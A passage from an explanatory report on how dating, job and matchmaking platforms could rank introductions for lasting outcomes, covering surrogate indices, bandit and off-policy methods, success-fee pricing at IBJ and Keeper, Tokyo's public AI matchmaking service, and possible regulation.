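The index is exactly right under the old ranking. But it gives every long conversation a 4% chance of leading to a lasting couple, so it scores a distant pair twice as high as a nearby one, and the ranking trained on it introduces only distant pairs. The company expects 67% more lasting couples than under the old ranking but gets 17% fewer.

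An engineer who noticed the problem could add distance to the index, but a real index will have other errors that nobody has noticed. An algorithm that compares millions of possible pairs is likely to choose some pairs because of those errors. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) points out that most criteria for a good early measure concern average effects, which aren't enough for personalised decisions. In the example, the index is right on average but wrong about both kinds of pair.

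People can exploit an index too. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of "metric gaming". A team finds that changes that raise use after seven days have usually also raised it after 60 days. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise seven-day use without raising 60-day use.

### Discounts at *The Boston Globe*

Training on predicted outcomes can work well in the right setting. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used an index to decide which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount to stop them cancelling. In a first experiment on about 45,000 subscribers, they chose 806 at random, with higher odds for people who seemed likely to cancel, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks.

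The researchers used older records to build a model that predicted three-year revenue from what each subscriber paid and read in the first six months. They used its predictions to learn a rule for who should get the discount. The model predicted that this rule, which selected 21% of subscribers, would raise revenue by $40 per subscriber over three years.

After 18 months, the researchers compared a rule based on predicted 18-month revenue with one trained on actual 18-month revenue. The two rules gave the same result for 72% of subscribers. The prediction-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber, but this could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from $24 less to $5 more). Rules trained directly on the first few months' revenue did not do detectably better than giving nobody a discount.

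Choosing an action can be easier than estimating its effect. If a discount would earn $10 from a subscriber and the index predicts $30, the rule is still right to offer it. Yang and colleagues prove that errors in the index do no harm as long as it correctly identifies the best option for each kind of person. In the dating example, however, the errors reverse the order of the two kinds of pair.

The researchers give the hypothetical example of a newspaper where only very loyal subscribers read certain articles. If an offer leads less loyal people to read them too, the index will overestimate how long those people will stay subscribed.

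### Learning before the final result arrives

A bandit algorithm learns by trying several options and gradually favouring those that do best. It learns slowly if each result takes months. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, tackled this problem at the streaming service Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to. Spotify already ranked podcasts by

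*score = chance that the user tries the podcast × expected days of listening in the 60 days after trying it*

The old system needed 60 days of data to estimate the second number, so it gave every new podcast the same default value. The new system starts with patterns from older podcasts and updates its forecast as listeners return or stay away. Suppose people typically listen to a podcast on 5 days, but podcasts with a strong first ten days usually reach 12. If a new podcast has a strong first ten days, its forecast moves from 5 towards 12, only a little if ten people have tried it and most of the way if a thousand have.

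Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the algorithm loses, on average, by not always choosing the best option. Early signals multiply this limit by e^(−V), where V measures how much the signals reveal about the final result. The limit stays the same if they reveal nothing (V = 0) and roughly halves if V is 0.7.

In simulations based on real listening data, the new algorithm did almost as well as one that received the 60-day results immediately. An algorithm that used only whether people came back the next day did badly. But without the patterns from older podcasts, the new algorithm did no better than one that waited for the full results.

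Spotify then tested the system for two months in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users.

| Change per recommendation shown | Recently released podcasts | All podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| People trying the podcast | Up nearly 30% | Down slightly |
| Days of listening within 60 days | Up over 50% | Up 7% |
| Minutes of listening within 60 days | Up over 50% | Up over 10% |

A team that looked only at how many people tried a podcast would have judged the system slightly worse overall.

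A dating app would have to adapt this method to learn about kinds of pairs instead of individuals. Spotify can use the first listeners' behaviour to advise later ones because thousands of people can try the same podcast, but nobody can go on thousands of first dates, and a person whose date goes very well may leave the app. The method also assumes that one user's result doesn't depend on what other users see, which is false when they compete for the same partner or job.

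Job sites are a little closer to Spotify, because a large employer may hire hundreds of people through the same site. The site could check whether the first few hires still work there after one, three and six months before it sends the employer many more candidates.

### Testing a new ranking on old records

A company can also use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from its records how a new ranking would perform before anyone sees it. In the dating example, distant pairs made up 20% of the old ranking's introductions and would make up 100% of the new one's. Each distant pair in the records therefore counts five times, and nearby pairs don't count. The 200 distant pairs produced two lasting couples, so the estimate is 2 × 5 = 10 lasting couples, which is correct.

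But this estimate depends on only two couples. If four distant couples had happened to last, the estimate would have been 20. Early outcomes are much more common, so estimates based on them are less affected by luck, but ordinary off-policy methods don't use them.

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two kinds of evidence by splitting the expected long-run outcome into two parts:

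*long-run outcome = part that early outcomes predict + part that depends on what the user was shown*

The surrogate index assumes that the second part is zero. In the example, the first part gives 20 couples. The second part subtracts 10, because 2% of the 500 long conversations under the new ranking lead to a couple, not 4%. This leaves the correct total of 10. The method can make this correction as long as it correctly estimates the difference between nearby and distant pairs with the same early outcome.

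The method needs records of what people saw and their early and late outcomes, along with the probability of each recommendation under the old and new rankings. Saito and colleagues tested it on three recommendation algorithms shown to about four million users of a music streaming service. They used the first week's data to predict how much people would stream in the third week. A surrogate-index method had mean squared errors 11% to 19% larger than their method's, and the best ordinary off-policy method had errors 9% to 15% larger.

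That is a useful improvement, but three weeks is short compared with a marriage or a career. The researchers also trained new rankings with their method, but only on artificial data. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) proposes a related approach, which runs the new system briefly and uses older records to estimate what would happen later.

Old records can't show outcomes for kinds of pairs that were never introduced under the old ranking. They also can't show the direct effect of something new, such as explaining to users why they might suit each other. *Representation Learning for Sample-Efficient CATE Estimation by Leveraging Multiple Outcomes* (2026) found in simulations that historical data still helped, though less, when much of a change's effect didn't come through the early outcomes.

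### Return visits as a sign of value

Another approach is to look at when people come back instead of what they click. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that impulsive enjoyment brings people back soon or not at all, while something useful keeps bringing them back for longer. Their model adds up the effects of a user's past visits:

*current visit rate = base rate + impulse effects, which fade quickly + usefulness effects, which fade slowly*

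Suppose a visit's impulse effect and usefulness effect each lead to 0.2 extra visits in total, and fade at the speeds used in the researchers' simulations, with time measured in days. Right after the visit, the impulse effect adds 0.8 to the daily visit rate and the usefulness effect adds 0.2. A day later, they add about 0.015 and 0.074, so the usefulness effect is about five times as large. The software can compare what people saw with when they returned to estimate which content each person finds useful and which only tempts them.

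Agarwal and colleagues tested this method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It chose content that was close to the most useful available. Maximising engagement could cut usefulness almost in half when users' impulses conflicted even slightly with their interests. The method couldn't separate the effects of impulse and usefulness when they faded at the same speed. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, and the researchers warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by appealing to impulses.

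On some services, return visits seem to be a better guide than activity. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People searched more to complete the same task, but gradually came back less often.

### When success ends the visits

In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a past visit can only increase the number of later visits. An introduction that ended a user's visits by leading to a lasting relationship would therefore look as worthless as one the user ignored. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) makes a similar assumption, that users leave when recommendations are regularly poor.

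The newspaper's method has the same problem if a dating app uses it to maximise subscription revenue, because people who find a partner stop paying. A job site that trained its ranking on workers' return visits would likewise undervalue jobs that people keep.

A matching platform would need to measure time in the match instead of time on the platform. A dating app could adapt Spotify's formula:

*score = chance of a match × expected months together in the two years after matching*

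If one introduction has a 20% chance of a match, and similar matches last half a month on average, it scores 0.10 (0.20 × 0.5). If another has an 8% chance, and similar matches last two months, it scores 0.16 (0.08 × 2) and ranks higher. The app could update its forecasts by asking matched people after one, three and six months whether they are still together and how satisfied each person is. A job site could use months in the job or, with consent, official earnings records.

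The software must also treat a user's silence as missing information, not as a failed match.

Recent work has applied parts of this approach to matching and employment. MRet and the Wantedly trial optimise for retention over about a month, which is later than a match but still measures use of the platform. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* estimates how job training affects different people's employment over years, which is closer to the right outcome, but it addresses who should get training rather than which employer to recommend.

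### Safeguards

One safeguard, re-estimating the index with fresh long-run data, can correct the index's predictions without fixing the ranking. In the dating example, the company would eventually learn from the new ranking's records that only 2% of long conversations lead to a lasting couple. The index would then correctly predict 10 couples, but the ranking wouldn't change, because distant pairs would still have more long conversations. To fix the ranking, the company would need to add distance to the index and have recent data on nearby pairs, which the new ranking no longer introduces.

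Training only on data from the new ranking can also cause errors. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes this problem in a simulated heated fluid. A model trained on random actions couldn't predict the flow pattern that appeared once the controller improved. A model trained alongside the controller could, but it was less accurate about the fluid's initial pattern. A matching platform should therefore keep some data from outside its current ranking in its training set.

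The app can get such data by making some introductions at random. In the example, 1.25% of nearby introductions and 1% of distant ones lead to a lasting couple. The app would need about 28,000 introductions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This is feasible for a large app, but it would still have to wait five years for the result.

Yang and colleagues included random exploration in a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers. They recalculated the best rule on many resampled versions of their data. If 70 of 100 such rules gave a subscriber an offer, that subscriber had a 70% chance of getting one. They also found some evidence that subscribers' responses had changed since the first experiment, so they used only the newer data to update the rule. Spotify's test, by contrast, included no deliberate exploration.

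Using several outcomes can reveal a mistake sooner. Suppose half of the long conversations between nearby people lead to a date, and a tenth of those between distant people do. The new ranking would then cut dates from 110 to 50 per 1,000 introductions, and the company could notice within weeks if it asked users whether they had met.

A matching system would have to choose the extra outcomes carefully, because a good change can look bad at first. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, total watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher after three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A rule against any fall in watch time would have ended the change too early. Their workshop participants preferred simple indices, partly because managers want to know why an index has changed.

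A company can also limit how far a new ranking departs from the old one. If distant pairs could make up at most 30% of introductions, the index would predict 13 lasting couples per 1,000 introductions, and the app would actually produce 11.75. The mistake would reduce the number of lasting couples by 0.25 instead of 2. But if the index had been right, the limit would have reduced the gain from eight couples to one, so the company should relax it as long-run results come in.

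*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) proposes a similarly cautious method, which gives the early measure itself less weight when the data leave open the possibility that it misrepresents the long-run effect. In simulations, this protection somewhat reduced predictive accuracy.

Even a long experiment can be hard to interpret if the algorithm keeps learning during it. If a ranking algorithm is retrained every day, the result describes the whole series of versions rather than the final one.

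## Changing how matching is paid for and supervised

Training a ranking on lasting couples takes years of follow-up, and a company that earns more from people who are still single has little reason to pay for it. A different way of charging could give the company a reason. Governments could also run matching services themselves or require companies to disclose more about how their rankings work.

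### Paying an agency when its client gets engaged

Some marriage agencies in Japan charge a fee when a client finds a spouse. IBJ runs several such agencies and a network that others can join. According to IBJ's *Marriage Hunting Service*, the network has about 106,000 members and arranges about 85,000 meetings a month. At its own agencies, IBJ charges each client 200,000 yen when they marry, so it collects 400,000 yen when two of these clients marry each other.

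A success fee doesn't remove the incentive to delay if the agency also charges by the month. Suppose the monthly fee is 15,000 yen and the success fee is 200,000 yen. Delaying a member's match by a month earns the agency another 15,000 yen, but it loses the success fee if the member gives up during that month. Delay is therefore profitable as long as the chance of giving up is below 7.5%. If 5% of members give up each month, the success fee would have to exceed 300,000 yen to make delay unprofitable.

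According to an IBJ brochure, there were 16,398 couples in 2024, and IBJ says the number exceeded 20,000 in 2025, over 4% of all marriages in Japan. But IBJ counts engagements that its members report, and some engagements end before the wedding.

IBJ also publishes the share of departing members who leave to marry, which dating apps rarely do. At IBJ Members, one of its own brands, the share is 54%. This figure separates members who leave to marry from those who leave for other reasons, but it omits everyone who is still looking. Suppose 1,000 people join, and a year later 270 have left to marry, 230 have left without a partner and 500 are still members. The "marriage rate" would be 54%, although only 27% of those who joined had found a spouse.

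The couples also decide quickly. IBJ's *Marriage white paper 2023* (2023) reports that successful couples date for about four months, a twelfth of the typical period. IBJ's *The Rule of '10 Encounters' and '120 Days of Dating'* (2026) derives a time limit for deciding from data on 19,112 successful members. Data on successful members alone can't show that a deadline helps, because couples who split up may have dated for just as long.

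People who join a marriage agency are probably more ready to marry than most, so a short courtship doesn't necessarily mean they were pressured. But IBJ's counsellors help members with their proposals, and the agency collects its fee only if the answer is yes. IBJ also sells weddings, rings, insurance and property to the couples it has matched, which gives it another reason to favour marriage and perhaps a small stake in the couple staying together.

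An agency could reduce the pressure by taking part of its fee later. Suppose the couple pay the full fee to an independent trustee, who gives the agency half at the engagement and half if they are still married three years later. If they have divorced, the second half goes to charity, so they save nothing by pretending to have split up. The agency would lose half its fee if it hurried a couple into a marriage that soon failed, but it would still earn the full fee from an unhappy marriage that lasted.

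### Keeper's marriage bounty

Keeper, a US matchmaking service that combines AI with human matchmakers, offers a "marriage bounty". Men typically pay about $50,000 if they marry through the service, according to VICE, and women can use it free. Keeper's founder wrote in *Dating Apps Are Designed For You To Fail* (2023) that "we only get paid when you get married".

The terms in Keeper's *Frequently asked questions* are different. Clients pay a fee for each match that both people accept, and owe the rest of the bounty at the first of five milestones:

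- a wedding
- a child together
- one partner's adoption of the other's child
- a year or more at the same legal address
- 18 months together since the introduction

With the later milestones, a couple can't avoid the fee just by never marrying, and Keeper doesn't need to push them into a wedding. But Keeper has to know whether they are still together. It can check an address fairly easily, but a couple who live apart could save tens of thousands of dollars by claiming to have split up.

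The match fees weaken Keeper's incentive too. Each fee is 20% lower than the last, and Keeper stops charging them once they add up to half the bounty. Fees that shrink this way can't total more than five times the first one, so the first fee would have to be about $5,000 or more for the total to reach half of a $50,000 bounty.

If the first match costs $5,000, ten failed matches bring in about $22,300. Keeper reports that 37% of accepted matches lead to a first date and that about one in ten first dates leads to a long-term relationship, so an accepted match has roughly a 3.7% chance of success. The first match would earn Keeper $5,000 for certain, plus an average of about $1,700 from the chance of collecting the remaining $45,000. Keeper still earns the most from clients who succeed, because the bounty caps the total, but it could also earn a substantial amount from a client it never expects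 to find a partner for.

Keeper's "one in ten" claim is hard to interpret. The 2023 post applies it to engagements, while the FAQ applies it to marriages in one answer and to long-term relationships in another. Global Dating Insights reports that Keeper has not disclosed how many matches it has made, so the claim could be based on two couples out of 20 dates or 200 out of 2,000.

Success fees also encourage matchmakers to choose clients who are easy to match. Suppose the fee is $10,000 and the work for each client costs the matchmaker $4,000. A client with a 50% chance of success brings in $5,000 on average and is worth accepting. One with a 10% chance brings in only $1,000, so the matchmaker will turn that person away or ask for a success fee of more than $40,000. *This matchmaker went viral when her $35,000 client took a date* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions a "bald tax" and a "short tax" for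 some men, which suggests that matchmakers charge more for clients who are harder to match. A published success rate is therefore of little use unless the matchmaker describes which clients it accepts.

### A single fee instead of a subscription

A platform could also charge a single fee, whatever the result. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares this with a subscription in a model of a monopoly dating platform. A user who pays the single fee can search until they find a lasting partner or run out of candidates. Users in the model value finding someone less the longer they search.

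Suppose a partner is worth $1,000 to every user at first, and this value shrinks by about 10% a month. Each user has about a 10% chance of finding a partner in any month, the supply of candidates is unlimited and the platform has no running costs. The table shows what the model's formulas give in this case.

| | Subscription | Single fee |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price | $50 a month | $500 |
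| Users who find a partner | 50% | 100% |
| Average revenue per user | $250 | $500 |
| Average user's gain after paying | $125 | $0 |

Subscribers who are still single give up after about seven months, because by then a partner is worth only $500 to them and a 10% chance of finding one is no longer worth $50. People who have paid the one-time fee have no reason to stop looking.

Cui and Hamilton prove that a single fee earns at least as much as a subscription when running costs are zero. If costs are low and users tend to lose interest before they find anyone, at least as many users also find partners under a single fee. A subscription always earns at least 37% of the profit from a single fee, and it earns more when costs are high, as they may be for a human matchmaker.

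They call the single fee a "win-win" for online dating. But in the example, the platform takes all the value of the extra matches, and users do better with the subscription than with the single fee. Users who valued a partner more than others did would keep some of the gain, because everyone pays the same fee.

How a platform charges also affects whom it shows. With a subscription, it earns the most by showing the candidates least likely to lead to a match first, while with a single fee it earns the most by starting with the most likely. This result assumes that users expect an average chance of a match throughout, so they don't notice that their early candidates are poor prospects. In practice, some would notice and cancel.

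The biggest practical problem is enforcement. A company that has already received the whole fee has no financial reason to keep working, while one that waits until a couple forms has to collect from people who no longer need it. Cui and Hamilton suggest that a government agency could use marriage records to enforce payment. They also mention Selective Search, an expensive matchmaker that sells a fixed number of introductions over a set period. Clients can easily check that they got the introductions, but the company isn't paid for creating lasting couples. The analysis is purely theoretical, so a real app would have to run a trial to show whether single fees improve matches.

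### Matching as a public service

Tokyo's government launched an AI matchmaking service, TOKYO Enmusubi, in September 2024. Users answer a questionnaire about their values, and the software recommends partners. The table combines counts that the Tokyo Metropolitan Government gave in November 2025 and April 2026 with later counts from NDTV's *Appy Marriages* and News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking*. "Serious couples" are all couples who have stopped meeting other people through the service.

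| Date | Applications | Serious couples | Marriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | About 28,000 | 230 | 106 |
| 20 April 2026 | About 34,000 | 660 | 208 |
| July 2026 | 36,000 | 760 | 265 |
| End of September 2026 | Not given | Not given | 337 |

About 17,000 people had registered by the end of September, so roughly 4% of them had married someone they met there. That share will probably rise, since many joined recently.

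These numbers don't show how many marriages the service caused. Applicants had to prove they were single and pass an online interview, as Tuoi Tre News' *Appy marriages* (2026) reports, and fewer than half of those who applied had registered by July. People who complete these steps are unusually keen to marry, and some would have found a spouse anyway through friends or a private agency. The totals also don't separate the AI's effect from that of the screening.

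City-wide figures are not much help in judging the service's effect either. Sim (2026), in *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies*, reports that marriages in Tokyo rose by 3,040 in 2025, to 79,481. The matchmaking service had produced 106 marriages by the end of that October. Even if all of them were in 2025 and none would have happened otherwise, they would account for only 3.5% of the increase. Tokyo was also spending heavily on childcare and other support for families.

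The count may also depend on how willing couples are to report their weddings. In May 2026 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government raised the reward from 5,000 to 8,888 points for couples whose stories it publishes, which may have encouraged more couples to report.

Tokyo can't currently track in a systematic way what happens to people after they attend its matchmaking events, News On Japan reports. But the events often attract more applicants than there are places, so the city could measure their effect by allocating places by lottery and, with applicants' consent, comparing the marriage records of winners and losers. If 5% of losers and 7% of winners married within two years, the city would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The events have already had 3,700 participants since fiscal 2023.

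This also makes it impossible to calculate a cost per marriage. Tokyo spent about 800 million yen on matchmaking programmes over the three fiscal years to 2025 and has budgeted another 700 million for fiscal 2026, but that money pays for both the events and the app. Neighbouring prefectures have budgeted far less, with 42.75 million yen for Kanagawa's project and 8.91 million for a Saitama programme that helps young people meet. A marriage centre that Saitama runs with private partners had passed 700 marriages by April 2026, according to Saitama Prefecture's *Koi-tama is Running a Free Registration Campaign* (2026). Like Tokyo's total, that figure doesn't show how many of those people would have married anyway.

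A public service doesn't lose subscription income when couples leave, but its managers may have other motives. Tokyo's government wants more marriages partly because it wants more births, although its governor, Yuriko Koike, told Sim that marriage is a matter of individual choice. Officials whose success depends on the number of weddings have much the same reason to hurry couples as an agency that charges a success fee.

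### AI matchmakers that offer fewer people

Several new dating services use AI to suggest a few people instead of showing users large numbers of profiles. One of them, Known, interviews users by voice for about half an hour and analyses their hesitations and laughter as well as their answers. Matched users can pay $15 to go ahead with a date, and the app then books the restaurant (Song, 2026, *AI Dating App*). They can't message each other until the morning of the date.

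This gives Known a reason to get people off the app and into a restaurant, but not necessarily to find them a lasting partner. Ten disappointing dates bring in ten times as much as one that leads to marriage, as long as the user doesn't give up. Known also writes a summary of why two people might suit each other, and because it earns nothing unless they agree to meet, it has a reason to oversell the match. Users can still refuse. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who did so because the man wasn't her type.

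The results Song describes come from one user's first two dates. The first led to nothing more, while the second lasted four hours and led to another date. Known could easily follow up with both people on a date, because it knows who agreed to meet, when and where. But it doesn't appear to have published figures on how its couples fare.

Overtone, a new service from Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, promises "highly curated introductions" based on voice and audio. Fullerton (2026), in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*, reports that it had raised $18 million from investors including Match Group and planned to launch later in 2026. McLeod has criticised feeds "trained on split-second impulses". But by August the company had not said how it would charge, so its incentives were still unclear.

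The large apps are adding similar features without giving up subscriptions. Grindr, a dating app and social network for gay people, charges $120 a month for Edge, an AI tier that assesses compatibility and recommends dates. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) reports that most add-ons cost $15 to $50. Subscribers make up less than 10% of Grindr's users but bring in over 80% of its revenue.

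At $120, Grindr loses more when a satisfied subscriber leaves, but it also has to offer something worth that price. Many of its users aren't looking for one lasting partner, so for them a long subscription may be a sign of success. Tinder's events and Hinge's suggested conversation starters could help people meet, but they don't change what either app earns from a couple who leave.

Showing fewer people doesn't by itself make the choice better. An app that picks three candidates badly leaves its users worse off than one that lets them look through 300. But offering few introductions makes it easier to test the AI's choices against random ones.

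### What regulators could require

Supervision could work without changing how platforms charge, and the simplest rule is to require disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others. But two dating apps could list the same criteria, such as age, distance and past likes, even if one trained its ranking to produce dates and the other to keep people paying.

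A stronger rule would require companies to state the objective itself and the period over which they measure it. A company could get around this by training its ranking to predict dates, then testing 20 versions and keeping the one that earned the most. It could truthfully report dates as its objective, even though it chose the final version by revenue.

An auditor could catch this by checking the company's ranking tests for a pattern of choosing revenue over dates. But the auditor would find nothing if the company never asked users about dates, so regulators would also have to require follow-up surveys of a random sample of users, including those who had left.

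The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits only of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must also assess serious risks to users' well-being and give approved researchers data for studying those risks. The first platforms that the European Commission placed under these rules, in 2023, included LinkedIn but no dating app. The audits check whether a platform has met its legal duties, which do not include showing that its matches last. Researchers would need consent and official records, as well as the platforms' data, to find out which couples stayed together or which workers kept their jobs.

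The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to strengthen consumer protection online, and its 2025 consultation covered addictive features, manipulative interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Limits on addictive features could reduce the time people spend swiping on impulse, but an app with a plain design could still recommend unsuitable people.

Some features are also hard to classify. A daily limit on free likes could protect users from compulsive swiping, but the plaintiffs who sued Match Group complained about limits that push people to pay. A regulator could ask whether the limit also applies to subscribers, since a limit that users can pay to remove probably isn't mainly meant to protect them.

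Job sites and school districts need somewhat different supervision. An auditor could check whether a job site ranks vacancies from employers who pay it more above equally suitable vacancies from other employers. A school district has no subscribers to keep, so the most useful rule might require it to save its lottery results and link them to students' later records.

| Remedy | What it rewards | How someone could game it | Evidence so far |
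|---|---|---|---|
| Success fee | Engagements, marriages or other milestones | Agencies pick easy clients or hurry couples; couples hide their relationship | IBJ reports many engagements; Keeper's success rate lacks a number of couples |
| Single upfront fee | Signing people up, then matching them cheaply | The company stops trying once it has the money | Theory only |
| Public service | Marriages that officials can count | Officials hurry couples or count marriages that would have happened anyway | 337 marriages in Tokyo, with no comparison group |
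| Fee per date | Dates that both people accept | The app oversells matches and profits from repeated disappointment | Individual users' stories |
| Expensive AI subscription | A service that people keep paying for | The app holds back good matches | No published comparison with cheaper plans |
| Disclosure of the objective | An objective that looks good in public | The company names one objective and chooses versions by another | No test of whether matches improve |
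| Audits and researcher access | Decisions the company can defend | The company avoids measuring outcomes that might embarrass it | EU rules reach the largest platforms; no test of whether matches last longer |
| Limits on addictive design | Less compulsive use | The company invents new features or sells exemptions | No test of the effect on lasting matches |
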